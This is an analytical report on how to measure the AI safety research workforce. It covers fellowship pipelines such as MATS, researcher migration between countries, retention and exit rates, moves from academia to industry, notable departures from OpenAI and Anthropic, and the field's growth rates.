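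Grant records are most useful for counting independent researchers, whom organisation lists tend to miss. A grant that pays a named person to work full-time for six months counts as half an FTE, whatever the amount. An analyst could add up the lengths of such grants and remove overlaps between funders, without having to estimate costs.

### How many fellows there are

Fellowships have become the usual way into technical safety research. A fellow typically spends a few months on a project with an experienced mentor. According to an April 2026 review of the field's hiring needs, 2,000–2,500 people would finish research fellowships that year, and a number in the mid-hundreds would finish governance and policy fellowships. The review doesn't make clear whether the larger figure includes the smaller one. Both numbers are estimates by one author, who had not yet published the underlying research.

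The number of people finishing a fellowship in one year would therefore exceed McAleese's total of 1,100 FTEs, but most fellowships are short. Among the programmes Larkin lists, the ERA fellowship in Cambridge lasts ten weeks, MATS 12 weeks, LASR Labs in London 13 weeks and the Astra Fellowship in Berkeley five months. If 2,250 fellows each spent 12 weeks in a programme, about 520 would be in one on an average day, equivalent to 520 FTEs over the year if they all worked full-time and fewer if some programmes were part-time.

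MATS is the best-documented programme, but it trains a minority of the fellows. Its *Summer 2026* describes its largest cohort so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. MATS is moving to three cohorts a year, which at that size would make 360 fellows, less than a fifth of the expected total.

### What acceptance rates measure

The April review found that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Larkin relays acceptance rates of 3–10% for selective full-time programmes and about 20% for part-time remote ones, but around 1.6% for the Anthropic Fellows Program. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) reports that, of 2,203 applicants for summer 2026, 804 reached mentor review, 189 were ranked by at least one mentor and 126, or 5.7% of applicants, received offers.

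In summer 2025, MATS accepted about 7% of applicants who completed every stage, which is probably the better figure to compare with the later 5.7%. The overall rate was 4.3%, but that includes people who began an application and dropped out, so comparing it with 5.7% could make MATS seem to have become easier to enter.

Acceptance rates also depend on how many people apply. According to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026), five successive cohorts attracted 1,184, 878, 1,454, 1,296 and 2,210 completed applications. If MATS had made 126 offers each time, its acceptance rate would have ranged from 5.7% to 14% with no change in the number of new researchers.

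The total number of applications doesn't show how many people want to enter the field, because many apply more than once. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026) reports that 569 of the summer 2026 applicants, about 26%, had applied to an earlier cohort. People also apply to several programmes at once. If 2,000 people all applied to the same five programmes, each with 40 places, every programme would accept 2% of its applicants, but up to 10% of the people could get a place.

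A low acceptance rate also doesn't show that most rejected applicants were unsuitable. In an analysis of three earlier cohorts, MATS (2026) found that information from applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. The analysis covers only people MATS admitted, so it can't show how rejected applicants would have done, but it suggests that the choice between two strong candidates is partly luck.

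### What "80% work in AI safety" means

MATS's best-known result, reported in 2026 when it had 527 alumni, is that 80% of those who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security. The share on its website is now 75% for everyone who finished before 2026. If the 2025 graduates made up a third of this group and the older ones were still at 80%, the rate for 2025 would be 65%. Newer graduates may need more time to find work, and the wording of the category also changed slightly.

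In an earlier survey, conducted in 2024, MATS heard from 72 alumni of its first four programmes, 46% of those it could have reached. Of these, 78% said they worked on alignment, but only 49% had a job or internship in it. The other 29% were doing independent research, and some of them may have been living on short grants or savings.

The 46% response rate implies that there were about 157 alumni, of whom 85 did not answer. About 56 respondents said they worked on alignment, so the true share would be 36% if none of the non-respondents did and 90% if all of them did. The true share is unlikely to be at either extreme, but alumni who left the field have less reason to answer a survey about it. For a later survey with 123 respondents, MATS (2026) warns that the sample leans towards engaged and successful alumni and treats the results as an upper bound.

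Survey results also depend on timing. More than 80% of MATS fellows now stay on for another six to 12 months with MATS funding, so a survey soon after the main programme would partly measure how many people MATS was still paying. MATS followed up one group of 36 fellows within five months of their extension. It found 61% working full-time on AI safety, but only 6% at technical safety organisations. A third were independent researchers, 22% were pursuing doctorates and 17% had not found a job.

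There is less evidence on other programmes. One analysis of 647 people from nine fellowships, a third of them MATS alumni, also found that about 80% worked in AI safety. Its author produced the figure quickly, without a formal definition, and described it as a rough guide. Less selective, shorter or remote programmes may well have lower rates.

### Why graduates are not all new researchers

Some people complete more than one fellowship, so adding up every programme's graduates would count them more than once. In the same nine-programme data, 80 of the 647 people (12%) had done another fellowship beforehand and 72 (11%) did one afterwards, a total of 139 people because some had done both. Among ERA fellows, 20% went on to another fellowship, compared with 7% of MATS fellows.

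Other fellows already work in the field, so a fellowship may help them but doesn't increase the number of people in it. For example, *2026 AI Policy Fellows*, a page of biographies from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, includes a senior fellow who works on national security policy at the UK AI Security Institute.

Many of the rest would have entered the field anyway. A 2022 introductory alignment course provides unusually helpful evidence because its organisers recorded what participants were doing beforehand. Of the 342 people they accepted, 18 already worked on AI safety. Through online searches and a survey, the organisers later found 123 working on it roughly full-time, but 85 of the additional 105 had already said they wanted a career in the field. The organisers thought most of the other 20 would not have entered without the course. The course may also have helped some of the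 85 find work sooner.

Funders have some evidence that their programmes change careers. Bergal describes a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked, or seemed likely to work, on reducing global catastrophic risks. When asked for the four biggest influences on their careers, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that her team funded. University groups came up most often, at 25%, while only six people (2%) named MATS, which was then quite new. But Coefficient ran the survey partly to evaluate its own grants, and respondents may not know what they would have done without the influences they named.

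This illustration starts from the midpoint of the 2026 estimate and shows how much these adjustments could matter together. Only the share with an earlier fellowship comes from data, and the last three rates are invented.

| People remaining after each step | Share kept | People |
|---|---:|---:|
| Finished a fellowship in 2026 | – | 2,250 |
| Had not done one before | 87.6% | 1,971 |
| Did not already work in the field | 90% | 1,774 |
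| Work in the field a year later | 60% | 1,064 |
| Would not have entered without a fellowship | 50% | 532 |

Someone updating a headcount would add the 1,064 and subtract everyone who left the field that year. A funder judging what fellowships achieve would care more about the 532. An analyst who forecasts the field's size by extending its past growth and then adding fellowship graduates would double-count the people who would have entered anyway.

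The number of jobs is another reason to doubt that most graduates become full-time researchers straight away. At its recent rate, the 80,000 Hours board lists about 1,500 AI safety jobs a year. If 43% of them involve research, as in Zurek's data, that makes about 650, and many require experience. Graduates also take doctoral places, independent grants and jobs that never reach the board. But programmes can train junior researchers much faster than the field can produce people to manage them. The April review found that organisations are short of senior staff to supervise newcomers, so they prefer to hire people who can already work independently.

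## Movement between countries

No register records whether someone who moves from Warsaw to Berkeley for a fellowship stays to build a career in the United States or leaves after five months, so analysts infer migration from other data. The degree method compares the country of a person's first degree with the country where they work now. The affiliation method tracks the addresses on a person's papers from year to year.

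The two methods can disagree about the same person, and both can be wrong. Suppose a researcher earns a first degree in Beijing, does a doctorate in California, publishes a first paper there and then returns to a job in Beijing. The degree method shows no move, while the affiliation method classifies this person as an American researcher who emigrated to China.

### Following the addresses on papers

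*Studying the brain drain* (Laudel, 2003) was an early test of the affiliation method on a small biomedical specialty. Laudel identified the specialty's leading researchers from citations and the participant lists of selective conferences, then tracked them through their addresses. The crucial problem, as with AI safety, was deciding who belonged to the specialty.

Later studies cover millions of people, but the steps are simple:

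1. Put all of a person's papers in order of publication year.
2. Give each year a country, usually the one that appears most often on that year's papers.
3. Choose a rule for which changes count as a move.

Subbotin and Aref (2020), in *Brain Drain and Brain Gain in Russia*, give an invented example with three papers.

| Year | Country on the paper | Most frequent country |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Russia | Russia |
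| 2013 | Russia and United States | Tie |
| 2015 | United States | United States |

Under this rule, a person moves when their most frequent country changes and the old one is no longer tied for first place. Russia is still tied for first in 2013 but not by 2015, so this researcher counts as an emigrant from Russia.

*The many faces of mobility* (Robinson-Garcia, Sugimoto and colleagues, 2018) would classify this person as a traveler, not a migrant. It counts someone as a migrant only if none of their countries from one publishing year appears in the next. Here, Russia appears in both 2012 and 2013, and the United States appears in both 2013 and 2015. A traveler is someone who adds a country without a clean break from the first.

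The number of researchers counted as moving between countries depends heavily on the rule used to define a move. Robinson-Garcia and colleagues studied nearly 16 million researchers and found that 3.7% had links to more than one country, but only 1.0% were migrants.

Many travelers, such as a professor with posts in London and Singapore, have two jobs at once. Others have moved, but publication lag makes them appear to keep their old affiliation. Suppose a researcher leaves London for Berkeley in January 2025, and that year publishes two papers written in London and one written in Berkeley. Subbotin and Aref's rule would date the move to 2026, when the American address first becomes the most common. The stricter rule would never record the move, because both countries appear in 2025.

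Gaps between papers make moves hard to date. If a researcher publishes nothing between 2021 and 2025, a move could have happened at any time in those years. *A gender perspective on the global migration of scholars* assigns each year's country using recent years as well as the current one, which smooths over odd years but can also record a real move late. No rule helps with people who stop publishing. A researcher who leaves a British university for an AI company in San Francisco, and whose new work stays internal, is still counted in Britain.

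A move is also unlikely to show up in the publication record of someone with few papers. More than half of the researchers in Robinson-Garcia and colleagues' data had only one paper. Among those with more than ten, about 20% had links to more than one country. An analyst studying safety researchers should therefore use all of their publications, not just those on safety.

Errors in matching papers to people can create false moves or hide real ones. If a database merges two researchers with the same name, one in China and one in Canada, they look like one person who moved. Subbotin and Aref cite an estimate that 1.7% of author records in Scopus may contain more than one person's papers. Only 5.2% of the researchers they studied were internationally mobile, so even a small number of merged records could distort migration estimates. They treated any record with more than six countries or more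 than 292 papers as suspicious and used software to split it where the papers looked too different.

Splitting one person's papers between two records can hide a move between countries. Moed and Halevi (2012), in *A Bibliometric Approach to Tracking International Scientific Migration*, checked 100 author records in chemistry and found that 27% of the researchers had at least one other record. Because software matches papers partly by employer, a move abroad makes a split more likely. Robinson-Garcia and colleagues therefore expect their method to undercount movement.

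To compare countries of different sizes, *International Migration in Academia and Citation Performance* (2021), a study of researchers in Germany, uses an annual rate:

net migration rate = 1,000 × (arrivals − departures) ÷ active researchers

If a country had 500 active safety researchers, 40 arrivals and 25 departures in a year, its rate would be 30 per thousand.

*Bilateral flows and rates of international migration of scholars for 210 countries* (Akbaritabar, Theile and Zagheni, 2024) provides yearly estimates for 1998–2020. These cover scholars in general and end before much of the recent growth in AI safety.

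### The Carnegie study and its predecessors

The best-known figures on AI researchers come from the degree method. MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank, applied it to authors at the 2019 and 2022 NeurIPS conferences. After MacroPolo closed, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang continued the series at the Carnegie Endowment with the 2025 conference. They included more than 10,000 of its 25,677 authors, or 10,280 according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026).

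All three editions treat the country where a person earned their first degree as their origin. They therefore count a British citizen whose first degree is from MIT as American in origin.

| Share | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| All sampled authors who took their first degree in China | 46% | 57% |
| All sampled authors who work in China | 27% | 41% |
| All sampled authors who work in the United States | 46% | 34% |
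| Authors with a Chinese first degree who work in China | 57% | 69% |

The last row is easy to confuse with the others. According to the headline from 凤凰网, nearly 60% of top AI talent took first degrees in China and 41% ended up working there. The 41% is a share of authors from all countries, not of the Chinese graduates, 69% of whom stayed.

The 57% of Chinese origin includes people who have lived abroad for decades, so it doesn't measure China's current workforce. The 69% includes people who earned a doctorate abroad and returned, because the method compares only where people got their first degree with where they work now.

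### What the American net gain means

Ma and Yang report that the United States had a net gain of 2,145 researchers in 2025 and China a net loss of 1,729. These figures appear to be the number of sampled authors working in each country minus the number who earned their first degree there, rather than migration during that year.

The published shares support this reading. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reports that 34.2% of a sample of 10,280 people, or about 3,516, work in the United States. About 13%, or 1,336, took their first degree there. The difference of 2,180 is close to 2,145, given the rounding. The gain therefore built up over whole careers, and some of these people may have arrived 30 years ago.

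By the same calculation, about 4,170 of the sampled authors work in China, and only around 100 of them took a first degree outside China. Of the 3,516 who work in the United States, nearly two-thirds took a first degree outside the country.

The study's 30-to-1 ratio for talent flows between the two countries is also a comparison of stocks. In 2025, 30 Chinese-origin authors worked in the United States for every American-origin author working in China, down from 46 in 2022. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that China has introduced a visa for scientists and offers large research grants. A sample of people's current jobs would show the effect of such policies only slowly.

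### Did Chinese researchers go home or never leave?

The share of authors working in China rose by about 13 percentage points in three years. Roughly half of the rise came from growth in the share of authors with Chinese first degrees, and the other half came from growth in the fraction of those graduates who work in China.

The number of Chinese-origin authors working abroad may have grown even as a higher share worked in China. Those outside China fell from about 20% of the sample to 18%, but NeurIPS accepted more than twice as many papers in 2025 as in 2022. If the number of authors grew in proportion, the number of Chinese-origin authors abroad nearly doubled.

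A follow-up of the 2019 sample suggests that most of the change came from people who never left China. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) looked up the 100 Chinese-origin researchers who had been at US institutions in 2019 for *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. One of those who returned, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, so even a few departures can matter.

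This design measures movement better than a comparison of two conferences because it follows the same people. But it begins with researchers who were already established in the United States, so it can't show how many students later chose not to come. It also counts an institution as American if its headquarters are in the United States, so someone at an American company's laboratory in Beijing would count as working at an American institution.

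Ma and Yang attribute the rise in the share working in China to better jobs there and tighter American visa rules. Both explanations are plausible, but degree and job records can't separate their effects.

### Limits of the NeurIPS sample

For the 2019 edition, MacroPolo used LinkedIn and personal websites to look up the careers of 675 authors from 175 randomly chosen papers. For a share near one half, chance alone gives a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. The real margin is wider because co-authors often work in the same country. With 10,280 randomly chosen authors, the margin would be under one point.

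The new sample may not be random, however. According to *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026), it consists of authors who had entered their full career histories on OpenReview, the site NeurIPS uses for submissions. A larger sample doesn't correct for differences between people who fill in their profiles and people who don't.

The Economist's separate analysis of the same conference, which 凤凰网 also reports, found that 51% of authors had started out in China. The two results would agree if 47% of the authors missing from Carnegie's sample were of Chinese origin. The two teams may also have read the records differently. The six-point gap between their results is far larger than the sampling error.

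Carnegie puts the American workplace share in 2022 at 46%, while Sheehan and Zhuang give 42% for the same edition, so the fall to 34% is either 12 or eight points. These discrepancies are much too small to explain China's rise.

Stan reports that AI coding tools helped process the histories and that people checked the results. Occasional mistakes would barely affect the large shares but could distort the small flows. The 30 to 1 ratio implies only about 50 American-origin authors working in China. If a tool mistook an American graduate degree for a first degree in 1% of the records of people working in China, the error would add about 40 to that count and cut the ratio to roughly 16 to 1.

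NeurIPS is also only one conference, and it selects for people who publish machine-learning research. The data company Digital Science, whose figures 凤凰网 quotes, counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, a ratio of 3.6 to 1, compared with 1.2 to 1 in Carnegie's sample. If leading American companies published less in 2025 than in 2022, the American share would have fallen even if no one had moved.

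Rankings of institutions are even less stable. Carnegie puts Peking University first, Tsinghua second and the South Korean university KAIST third. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* cites an AI World ranking of the same conference's authors that puts Tsinghua first and Google second.

### What is known about safety researchers

Nobody appears to have published a migration estimate for AI safety researchers. All the figures above describe AI researchers or scientists in general, and there are good reasons not to apply them to safety researchers. For example, American addresses are more common than Chinese ones on the safety articles in ETO's data, while more authors in Carnegie's data work in China than in the United States.

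There is better evidence on where safety researchers work than on where they come from. OpenAI, Anthropic, METR, Redwood Research and the Astra Fellowship are in the San Francisco Bay Area. Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and LASR Labs are in London. People probably move to both places for these jobs and programmes, but staff lists don't show how many came from abroad rather than from elsewhere in the same country. *Global subnational estimates of migration of scientists reveal large disparities* uses papers from 1996 to 2020 to track moves between regions as well as countries. The same approach could show whether a safety researcher in London came from Edinburgh or Toronto.

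Fellowships would need special treatment in such a study. Suppose a student in Warsaw publishes a paper there in 2025, spends five months at Astra, publishes the resulting paper with a Berkeley address in 2026, and publishes from Warsaw again in 2027. The study would count two international moves under either affiliation rule, but none if the student used the Warsaw address on all three papers. Programme records could show whether fellows had relocated if they gave each fellow's country before the fellowship and a year after it.

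Policy researchers can't move between countries as easily as technical researchers can. According to the April 2026 review of the field's hiring needs, people who work on American policy usually have to spend a lot of time in Washington, and those who work on European policy in Brussels. Some government posts also require citizenship or a security clearance. An experienced analyst may therefore be unable to take an equivalent job in another country, even where employers are short of staff.

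Visa rules affect technical staff too, though nobody has measured how many safety researchers they keep out. Stan reports a Trump administration proposal to charge $103,265 for new H-1B visas, which many American employers use to hire skilled foreigners. That would be 23% to 41% of the first year's salary for the research post METR advertised. For a small non-profit that pays a junior researcher $100,000, the fee would double the first-year cost. Large AI companies could afford it more easily, so it might change which employers hire foreign safety researchers as well as how many come.

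Existing data could provide a first estimate of this movement. In 2025, about 6% of the papers at the three leading machine-learning conferences were about safety. If safety papers have a typical number of authors, roughly 600 people in Carnegie's sample should have written one. Matching the published list of safety papers to these people's OpenReview histories would show the countries where they earned their first degrees and the countries where they work now. The estimate would have a sampling margin of about four percentage points and would cover only conference authors.

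## Movement between employers and out of the field

If a safety researcher leaves OpenAI for Anthropic and stays in San Francisco, OpenAI loses an employee but the field's total does not change. The move would not appear in a migration study.

Analysts usually look for job moves in public records:

- Career histories, such as LinkedIn profiles, give employers and dates, but people often update them late.
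- Comparing an organisation's staff page with an archived copy from a year earlier shows who has gone. It doesn't show where they went, and it misses anyone who joined and left in between.
- Company announcements mostly cover senior hires and reorganisations.
- Press reports favour people who leave and explain why.

Payroll records are more complete than any of these sources, but few researchers can access them, and the records don't show what a person works on.

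### Retention and exit rates

An exit rate describes a fixed group of people over a fixed period, and retention is the share who remain.

exit rate = people in the group who left ÷ people in the group at the start

retention rate = 1 − exit rate

The departure rate depends on whether it counts people who change jobs or only those who leave the field. *Bridging the Divide* (2025), a study of gender gaps in data science and AI, distinguishes turnover (changing job roles) from attrition (leaving the industry).

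| Situation a year later | People |
|---|---:|
| Still on the safety team | 28 |
| On a product team at the same company | 3 |
| In a safety job at another employer | 6 |
| In a job outside safety at another employer | 3 |

The team lost 12 people, an exit rate of 30%. The company lost nine (22.5%), and the field lost six (15%).

Measuring how long people stay in safety research is harder, because most of them haven't left yet. Suppose 100 people entered the field, 40 of them three years ago and 60 one year ago. If 34 have since left, we don't yet know how long the other 66 will stay.

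| Year in the field | People observed for that year | Left during it | Share who stayed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 100 | 20 | 80% |
| Second | 32 | 8 | 75% |
| Third | 24 | 6 | 75% |

Only 32 people appear in the second row because the 48 recent entrants who remain have not yet had a second year. Multiplying the three shares gives a three-year retention rate of 45%. An analyst who assumed all 66 current researchers would stay permanently would report 66%.

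Statisticians call the records of people still in post "censored" because they show only a minimum length of stay. The table uses the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts each person for as long as the data cover them. The method assumes that recent entrants will behave like earlier ones, which is doubtful in a field that has changed so quickly.

Studying only the leavers underestimates how long people stay. More than half of the 34 leavers left within a year, but 60% of entrants stay for at least two years.

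### From universities to companies

The best evidence on moves from universities to companies covers AI and computer science researchers in general, not safety staff. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) followed 150,000 computer science researchers and found a major shift towards top technology firms between 2005 and 2020. They also compared researchers whose papers a leading AI conference accepted with similar researchers whose papers it rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top firm within one to three years by two to six percentage points.

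For 500 accepted authors, that would mean 10 to 30 extra moves. The comparison is with similar authors who just missed acceptance, so it is fairly good evidence that publication itself helps people get these jobs. A safety fellowship that helps its fellows publish might therefore also help companies recruit them, though nobody has tested this.

In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) linked the publication records of 42,000 AI researchers in the United States to Census Bureau payroll data, which let them follow people whether or not they published. By 2019, 68% of these researchers worked in industry, up from 48% in 2001.

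The share of university AI researchers who moved to industry each year rose from 2.2% in the early 2010s to 3.4% in the early 2020s. At 2.2% a year, about 20% of a group would have moved to industry within ten years, and at 3.4%, about 29%. Among researchers under 40, the yearly rate reached 6.6% in 2021. About 70% of those who left universities remained in industry over the next five years.

Pay is an obvious reason to move to industry. After adjusting for differences such as age and field, Akcigit and colleagues found that researchers who moved to industry earned 63% more than those who changed jobs within academia.

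They also found that the increase in young researchers' moves after 2017 was in moves to "incumbents", firms at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees. That result is weak evidence about the companies that employ many of today's safety staff, because OpenAI and Anthropic are too young to qualify and the data end in 2021. Google, founded in 1998, reached the age threshold just as the increase began, which may explain part of the increase.

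Two earlier studies relied on publications. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025) used affiliations in OpenAlex and found that young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions were the most likely to move. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) had already measured flows in both directions using survival regression, which relates the timing of a move to a person's characteristics and accounts for people who have not moved yet.

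### Where a non-profit belongs

These studies divide employers into academia and industry, which suits AI safety badly. Akcigit and colleagues treat nearly every employer other than a university as industry, so a researcher who left Berkeley for METR, a non-profit, would count as leaving academia for industry.

In *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024) classified the affiliations on 20,549 conference papers as industry or academic. When they could match an organisation to a standard register, they counted it as industry only if the register listed it as a company, so charities and government bodies counted as academic.

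The coding that groups non-profits with universities was designed to find papers co-written by university and company researchers, not to track job moves. Applied to careers, it would miss the move from Berkeley to METR, a non-profit, and would record a later move from METR to Anthropic as a departure from academia. Akcigit and colleagues' coding would record the first move as a departure from academia and miss the second. A study of safety researchers would need at least four categories: universities, companies, non-profits and government.

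### Researchers who stop publishing

Researchers who move to a company often stop appearing in the publication data. Akcigit and colleagues found that three years after the move, researchers wrote about 64% fewer papers a year than if they had followed the pattern of people who moved between universities. Their chance of publishing anything in a given year was 30 percentage points lower. The affiliation method therefore misses or misdates many of these moves.

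Counting papers also distorts estimates of how many researchers work in industry. Industry's share of AI researchers rose by 20 percentage points between 2001 and 2019, while its share of AI papers rose by only about five. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that the percentage of empirical papers with an industry author at five AI conferences has fallen since a peak between 2018 and 2021. This is more likely because companies now publish less of their researchers' work than because researchers were returning to universities.

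Some analysts infer that researchers have left when they stop publishing. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) treats scientists as having left academia if they publish nothing for three years. Its main comparison, between scientists who use AI in their research and those who don't, also held with thresholds of two and four years. The rule is therefore reasonable for comparing two groups, but it would be a poor way to measure exits from AI safety, because some employers in the field keep research internal.

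People also come back. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* follows a fixed group of machine-learning authors, of whom 588 published at ICML or NeurIPS in 2015 and 865 did in 2021. At least 277 of them therefore published there in 2021 but not in 2015. They may have spent the gap writing for other conferences, working on unpublished projects or doing something else.

### Between companies, non-profits and government

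The available evidence on moves between employers of safety researchers comes mostly from individual careers. According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), Chris Olah, whose interpretability research underlies much of Anthropic's safety work, was at Google Brain from 2015 to 2018, then joined OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. His employment record shows two moves, but his research stayed within the field throughout.

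Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team and was about to join METR, a non-profit, when he wrote *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). His move reduced the size of Anthropic's team but not of the field.

Such cases show that people make these moves, but not how often. Nobody appears to have published a table of how many people move between AI companies, non-profits and government institutes. An analyst could build one from a few years of archived staff pages by looking up where each person who disappeared from a page went next. The table would probably be most reliable for small non-profits that list everyone and least reliable for the large companies, which don't.

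### OpenAI's safety staff in 2024

The estimate that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who joined the company in 2022 and quit in April 2024. In August he told Goldman that about 16 remained of roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety, which implies that about 14 people, or 47%, had left. If there were 28 to 32 people at the start and 15 to 17 remained, the share who left was between 39% and 53%.

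Kokotajlo was a critic of the company, had been gone for four months, and did not publish a list. But Goldman names ten other people who had left, including Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led the Superalignment team. If all ten were among the original 30, readers can identify 11 of the 14 people who left, including Kokotajlo. The figure is rough but seems unlikely to be wildly wrong.

OpenAI did not comment at first. A spokesperson later said the company was "proud of our track record" on capable and safe systems and agreed that rigorous debate about AI risks was crucial. In the published statement, the company neither confirmed nor disputed Kokotajlo's numbers.

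Some people who left OpenAI continued safety research elsewhere. Fortune (2024) reported that Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, had joined Anthropic, and that Sutskever had founded a company to focus more on safe AI. If those three were among the 14, at most 11 of the 30 (37%) had left the field. The true share could be far lower, because this calculation assumes that all 11 left the field.

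The departures of Schulman and Sutskever also show how uncertain it is who belongs in the starting group. Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and helped shape GPT-2 and GPT-3, so only part of his work there was about safety. According to Fortune, both men left to focus more on safe AI. If they did, their moves may have increased the time spent on safety research, even though they are usually described as losses to the field.

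By October, Fortune was describing the people who had left as around half of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff", a wider group than the AGI safety staff Kokotajlo had counted. Kokotajlo also said that some of those who remained had moved to other teams where they could do similar work.

### The resignations of 2026

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of racing towards superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. Coxon wrote that he had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Pretraining is the stage when a model learns general abilities from large amounts of data. AFP's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reported that he had decided to leave the industry. Although he warned about safety, his job was not in safety research, so a count of safety staff should not have included him or fallen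 when he resigned.

David Robinson is harder to classify because he led the writing of the safety reports that accompanied OpenAI's major launches, which would count as safety research under some definitions and as support under others. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) describes his argument that OpenAI's fast-paced culture makes failures more likely.

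Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson as writing that three and a half years made him "among the longest-tenured employees at the company". Fast hiring would produce this result even without a high exit rate. OpenAI had at most 770 employees when he joined in 2023 and more than 4,000 by March 2026, so even if nobody had left, more than four-fifths of the staff would have been newer than him.

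Bot Mutiny also mentions reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Dismissals should count toward an exit rate but not toward a tally of people who quit in protest.

### Why public resignations are a poor sample

Most people who change jobs don't write publicly about it, and companies rarely announce junior hires. Suppose AI companies employ 500 safety researchers. In one year, 75 leave and 150 arrive, and newspapers report five of the departures and none of the arrivals. Readers can't tell from this coverage that the workforce grew by 15%. They also can't calculate the exit rate, which is also 15% if everyone who left was among the original 500.

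Public statements about departures can also cluster without any rise in departures, because one resignation can make people who have already left more willing to speak. Benton had left Anthropic about two weeks before he published his account. He had planned to write about the decision at some point, but Coxon's resignation prompted him to say more that week.

Some people who stay share the concerns that leavers give as reasons for leaving. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, two safety leaders who were still at Anthropic, publicly supported some of Coxon's claims. Benton wrote that many of his former colleagues were terrified by the risks of the systems they were building. A survey that found widespread alarm among safety staff would therefore be weak evidence that many were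 about to leave.

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio argues that safety work at these companies isn't slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicts with releasing the next model. He acknowledges real reasons to stay, above all employees' access to information and resources. He can offer people who leave an alternative at LawZero, a non-profit he founded that tries to build AI that is safe by design.

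If 20 safety researchers followed Bengio's advice and left the companies for non-profits, the companies' safety headcount would fall by 20 and the field's total would not change. If the companies then replaced them with 20 people from outside the field, the total would rise by 20. The total would fall only if some of those who left gave up safety research and nobody replaced them. Bengio and those who stay disagree about where a researcher can do the most good, and a headcount could not settle that either.

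### Moves between safety and capabilities work

A person can enter or leave the field without changing jobs. An engineer at an AI company might spend a year testing models for deception and the next year making them better at coding, with the same title and manager. Others move in the opposite direction. A reorganisation can also change someone's label while their work stays the same.

Publications can reveal some of these changes. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* tracks computer scientists across the subfields of AI, systems and theory. It labels each author each year by the subfield in which they published the most papers, and records a migration when the label changes from one active year to the next. An analyst could use the same rule with "safety" and "capabilities" as the labels.

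The rule would produce many false moves among people who publish little. Suppose four-fifths of a researcher's papers are about safety, on average, and this never changes. With one paper a year, the label would change by chance from one year to the next 32% of the time. With five papers a year, it would change 11% of the time. Requiring the new label to last for two or three years would remove many of these false moves, but it would also record real ones late.

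A majority rule also hides large changes in working time. Someone who goes from 100% safety work to 60% keeps the safety label, while someone who goes from 60% to 40% loses it. The first change removes 0.4 FTE from the field and the second removes 0.2.

The study's series for people moving into a subfield includes both new authors whose first label is in that subfield and people who switch from another one. For AI safety, an analyst should report the two groups separately, because a rise in new doctoral students would have different causes from a rise in researchers switching from capabilities research.

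None of this works for research that companies don't publish, where only the employer or the researcher could report a change of project.

### People who leave the field

Data on former safety researchers are even scarcer. MATS reports that 80% of its earlier alumni work in AI safety or security. The other 20% includes people who never found a job in the field as well as people who worked in it and then quit, and only those who quit should count towards an exit rate.

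The simplest way to measure exits would be to repeat Sheehan and Zhuang's follow-up of Chinese-origin researchers in the United States, but with safety staff. An analyst could take 300 people from archived staff pages, look each of them up a year later and record whether they still worked on safety. If 10% had left, the sampling margin would be about 3.5 percentage points either way.

Finding everyone would be the hard part. If the analyst confirmed that 24 of the 300 had left the field but could not trace another 30, the exit rate could be anywhere from 8% to 18%. The higher end is more plausible than it looks, because people who have left AI safety are less likely to appear on the websites the analyst would search.

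## How fast the field has grown

Nobody has complete records of who enters and leaves AI safety, so analysts measure its growth by comparing totals from different years. The published totals cover periods of different lengths, but a simple formula converts each pair to an annual rate:

annual growth rate = (later total ÷ earlier total)^(1 ÷ number of years) − 1

ETO found that the number of AI safety articles grew by 312% between 2018 and 2023. This means the number rose to 4.12 times its 2018 level in five years, an average growth rate of about 33% a year. Misreading "312% growth" as a factor of 3.12 would give 26%, and counting 2018–2023 as six years of growth instead of five would give 27%.

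| What the series counts | Earlier total | Later total | Annual growth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Safety articles, broad definition (ETO) | 1 (2018) | 4.12 (2023) | 33% |
| Safety papers at three conferences | 101 (2023) | 744 (2025) | 171% |
| Safety papers at ten conferences (*Whose Safety?*) | 34 (2020) | 1,282 (2025) | 107% |
| McAleese's total FTEs, rounded | 400 (2022) | 1,100 (2025) | 40% |
| McAleese's technical FTEs | 277 (2022) | 604 (2025) | 30% |
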